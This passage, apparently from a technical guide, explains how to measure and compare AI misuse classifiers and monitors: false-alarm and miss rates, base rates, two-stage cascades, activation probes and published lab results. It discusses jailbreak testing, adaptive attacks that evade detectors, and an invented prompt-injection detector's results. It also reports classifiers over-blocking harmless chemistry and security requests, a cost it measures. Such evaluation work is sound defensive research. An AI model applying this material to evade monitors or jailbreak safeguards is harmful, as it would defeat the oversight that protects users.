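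F1 can still rank the detectors wrongly when the traffic is realistic. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, A's F1 falls to 0.08 and B's to 0.46, so B now scores higher, even when a miss costs as much as 200 false alarms and A is the cheaper detector. This happens because F1 gives a false alarm and a miss the same weight. F1 can be convenient for developers comparing versions of a model on one dataset, but an owner whose errors have unequal costs should calculate those costs instead.

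### Weights that hide a base rate

Some developers assign weights to error rates directly. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were Gemini models prompted to judge each request. Others were activation probes, small classifiers that read the internal values a language model already computes while processing a prompt. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted models.

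The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of three error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for the FPR on ordinary prompts, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the FPR on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They wanted ordinary users to almost never be flagged, but could accept an occasional false alarm on a security question.

Under the expected-cost formula, weights of 50 and 5 mean that a miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms if one input in 1,000 is an attack, but as much as about 10,000 if one in 100,000 is. A team that copies the weights to a service with a different base rate therefore changes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, perhaps without noticing.

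The table shows the paper's error rates averaged over two sets of ordinary prompts, two sets of harmless security questions and five sets of attacks. The published weighted errors match a weight of 2 for misses, although the paper states 5. The last column shows the weighted errors recalculated with a weight of 5.

| Classifier | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, security questions | Miss rate | Weighted error, published | Weighted error, misses at 5 |
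|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 2.04% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 9.9% | 19.0% | 2.21% | 4.1% |
| Attention probe that takes the highest score in the prompt | 1.2% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 2.50% | 3.6% |
| Simple linear probe | 0.8% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 6.18% | 12.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks above the attention probe with one set of weights and below it with the other, so anyone who uses a weighted score should try several plausible weights and report whether the ranking changes. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their error bars are wide, so even if the top three stay in the same order across weights, that order might not hold on new data.

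Averages can also hide a failure on one kind of input. The simple probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. An owner whose users upload whole code repositories would want to see the miss rate on long prompts separately.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have been measured on robustness, false alarms and compute use. They screen prompts and answers for content that could help someone make weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In the first version, one classifier read the user's prompt and another scored the answer as the model wrote it, so it could stop an answer partway through.

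*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) chose the thresholds that maximised detection while keeping false alarms within set limits. The classifiers could raise the FPR by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On single-turn WildChat prompts, the FPR could be at most 5%.

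Classifiers trained to block chemical-weapons content cut the success rate of a held-out set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The starting rate was high partly because the researchers had removed any prompt that failed to get harmful content from a model without safety training.

The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (19 extra refusals) on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's live traffic, with a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.59 points. They also added 23.7% to the estimated cost of running the model. The conversations used for this estimate averaged about 19,300 input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 600 output tokens, so the overhead could be quite different for short prompts with long answers.

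False alarms were much more common in chemistry. The FPR was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. Of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. An average user would rarely have noticed the classifiers, but they might have blocked a research chemist every day, as later happened to biologists using Claude Fable 5.

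The paper is best known for more than 3,000 hours of testing by human attackers, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. But those attackers tested an earlier version of the defence, which had a far higher refusal rate.

| Version | Refusals on live traffic | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for several kinds of weapon | about 44% of traffic | over 3,000 hours of human attacks, with no universal jailbreak |
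| Improved version for the same subjects | about 1.74% | replayed prompts from the human attacks |
| Improved version for chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | automated jailbreaks |

The human testing in the first row and the refusal rate in the last row come from different versions of the system, so it would be wrong to combine them. A version that refuses almost half of all traffic should be harder to break than one that refuses very little. The improved version had a lower attack success rate than the prototype on replayed prompts, which is encouraging. But human attackers wrote those prompts for the prototype, so the prompts may have been less effective against a different version.

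### The four systems of 2026

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four later versions. The "last-generation" system is their own reimplementation of the 2025 design. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the prompt that produced it. In the other two systems, a lightweight classifier decides which exchanges a more compute-intensive one should check.

| System | Computing cost relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic |
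|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

On these figures, the two-stage cascade beats both the last-generation system and the exchange classifier on all three measures, although its lead over the exchange classifier in vulnerabilities is negligible. A buyer can therefore rule out those two systems without deciding how to weight the measures.

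That leaves the cascade, in which testers found five vulnerabilities, and the production-grade system, in which they found one. These counts are too small to show which is more robust. The choice then depends on whether an eightfold reduction in computing is worth 140 extra refusals per million queries, and for most owners it probably is.

Even the difference in refusals is uncertain, because the systems guarded different models and handled different traffic. The production-grade figure comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the classifiers on live traffic without letting them block anything.

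Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, a fall of 87%. The fall is only 32% when measured against the last-generation system in their table. This smaller figure is the fairer measure of progress because the 2025 classifiers covered a different set of subjects and had looser limits on false alarms.

To compare the classifiers' robustness fairly, the researchers first set their thresholds to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Otherwise, a classifier could look more robust because it refused more. For the cascade, 0.1% was the refusal rate of the more compute-intensive classifier when used alone.

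Equal refusal rates on WildChat don't guarantee equal rates elsewhere. The last-generation and exchange systems both had the 0.1% setting, yet they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. In another comparison, a probe with the same setting flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. WildChat contains few such requests, so calibrating on it does little to limit false alarms for scientists. (These are also flag rates, which include any correct refusals.)

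### Why a two-stage filter can start with many false alarms

In a two-stage filter, an alarm from the first classifier only sends the exchange to the second. A harmless exchange is blocked only if both object to it:

FPR of the filter = FPR of stage 1 × share of those false alarms that stage 2 confirms.

If stage 1 flags 10% of harmless exchanges and stage 2 confirms one in 200 of these, the filter's FPR is 0.05%. The same multiplication works against detection:

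TPR of the filter = TPR of stage 1 × share of those detections that stage 2 confirms.

If stage 1 misses 20% of attacks, the filter can't catch more than 80%, however good stage 2 is. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to catch nearly everything hostile, and stage 2 can remove most of the resulting false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. In the production-grade system, stage 1 sent about 5.5% of traffic to stage 2, and the filter refused 0.05%. Refusing everything stage 1 flagged would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

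The number of alarms from stage 1 still matters for cost:

cost per exchange = cost of stage 1 + share passed on × cost of stage 2.

In the cascade, stage 1 uses about a third as much compute as stage 2 and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run stage 2 on everything. The production-grade system replaces stage 1 with an activation probe that uses almost no compute, so its total is about 0.055. This is about 8 times less than the cascade, which matches the saving in the table.

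An attacker needs to get past only one of the stages, so the adaptive attack should target the whole filter, not only each classifier separately. The stages are harder to fool together if they rely on different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. The production-grade system uses such an average for its final decision.

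Kramár and colleagues used a different two-stage design, in which the probe accepts low-scoring requests, blocks high-scoring ones, and passes only the uncertain ones to Gemini. When the probe passed on about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. Passing on more than the best share increased the cost and also worsened the results, because Gemini then overruled some of the probe's correct decisions. These results also have wide error bars.

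### What other laboratories publish

OpenAI also uses a two-stage monitor. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the whole monitor caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test. The card gives no FPR for the monitor, so readers can't tell whether these rates reflect good detection or a low threshold.

It does give refusal rates for the model without the monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but it responded safely to slightly fewer of the most severe biology requests (94.3%, compared with 95.8%). These figures can't replace the monitor's missing FPR, because the monitor may still block a user whose request the model accepts.

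OpenAI also tested its strongest known universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. The jailbreak succeeded on 83.0% of tasks with blocking turned off, 10.0% with the safeguards on and 0% after further changes. The last figure covers only the attack that prompted those changes. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected more testing to find others. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before and can inconvenience harmless users, but it does not say how often they do so.

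Two months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than intended and might interrupt legitimate work, but again did not report how often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote its fixed jailbreak prompts to beat earlier models, which lowers the older models' scores. If the cybersecurity set was made the same way, part of the gap reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts.

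The Astra card includes one comparison of the right kind, a plot of how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra does better on both than its predecessors. This is evidence that OpenAI did not make Astra safer by making it refuse more legitimate requests, at least on those prompts. Like the biology figures for GPT-5.6, the plot covers the model without the surrounding safeguards. Outside testers can include those safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* used benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts to assess them.

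The fullest recent account is *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, from Reflection AI, a smaller laboratory. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for detecting cyber misuse while an agent works, and compared it with several language models used as monitors, including Kimi K3. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless agent sessions in the validation data, then kept those thresholds for new kinds of input.

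| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught in agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful single requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests about security flagged | 5.73% | 2.93% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe is clearly better at finding harm within agent sessions, but on single requests it catches only slightly more harmful ones and flags almost twice as many harmless ones. If one in 1,000 single requests is harmful and the harmless ones all resemble those in the test, the probe is the better choice only when a miss is more than about 870 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison in the last row is looser because Kimi K3 judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token, and their thresholds were chosen separately.

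The probe's FPR was 5.44% on harmless sessions from the main test set, slightly above the 5% target and about ten times its rate on the coding sessions. Reporting a single FPR for this detector would have misled either coders or security researchers.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had developed against the unprotected model. The success rate was 8.27% without the probe and 0.56% with it, counting every flagged attack as blocked. At least one unflagged attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, down from 77 without the probe. The attacker had not been run against the probe, so these results don't measure robustness to an adaptive attack.

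The probe's computing overhead depends on whether an owner measures total output or output per GPU (the kind of chip that runs the model). With 64 users at once, running the probe on an extra GPU lowered total output by only 0.6%, but the system then used five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. When the probe shared the original four, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. An owner short of hardware would prefer the shared arrangement because output per GPU falls less.

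### A reporting table

The table below shows how to present these measurements on one page, using an invented detector that screens what an AI agent reads. The tester took one input from each task so the results would be independent, and used Wilson intervals throughout. The costs count a miss as equal to 200 false alarms, as in the first example.

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | version 2.3, October 2026; screens emails and web pages | |
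| Hostile input | any planted instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it | |
| Threshold | 0.87, set for an FPR of 0.1% on 100,000 separate benign inputs, then frozen | |
| FPR, ordinary emails | 48 of 60,000 (0.08%) | 0.06% to 0.11% |
| FPR, ordinary web pages | 52 of 40,000 (0.13%) | 0.10% to 0.17% |
| FPR, harmless texts about attacks | 180 of 2,000 (9.0%) | 7.8% to 10.3% |
| TPR, undisguised attacks | 820 of 1,000 (82.0%) | 79.5% to 84.3% |
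| Attack budget | full knowledge of the detector and threshold; any rewording that keeps the instruction's aim; 500 queries to a private copy; one final try | |
| TPR, adaptive attack | 172 of 400 (43.0%) | 38.2% to 47.9% |
| Agent obeys the adaptive attack, no detector | 260 of 400 (65.0%) | 60.2% to 69.5% |
| Agent obeys the adaptive attack, with detector | 148 of 400 (37.0%) | 32.4% to 41.8% |
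| Harmless tasks an attacker can get blocked | 66 of 300 (22.0%) | 17.7% to 27.0% |
| Computing | 1.5% added to the agent's running cost; median delay of 40 milliseconds | |
| Assumed daily traffic | 1,000,000 inputs, 0.1% hostile; benign inputs 60% emails and 40% web pages | |
| Daily errors, undisguised attacks | 180 misses and 999 false alarms; cost 36,999 | |
| Daily errors, all attacks adaptive | 570 misses and 999 false alarms; cost 114,999 | |
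| Not tested | images; languages other than English | |
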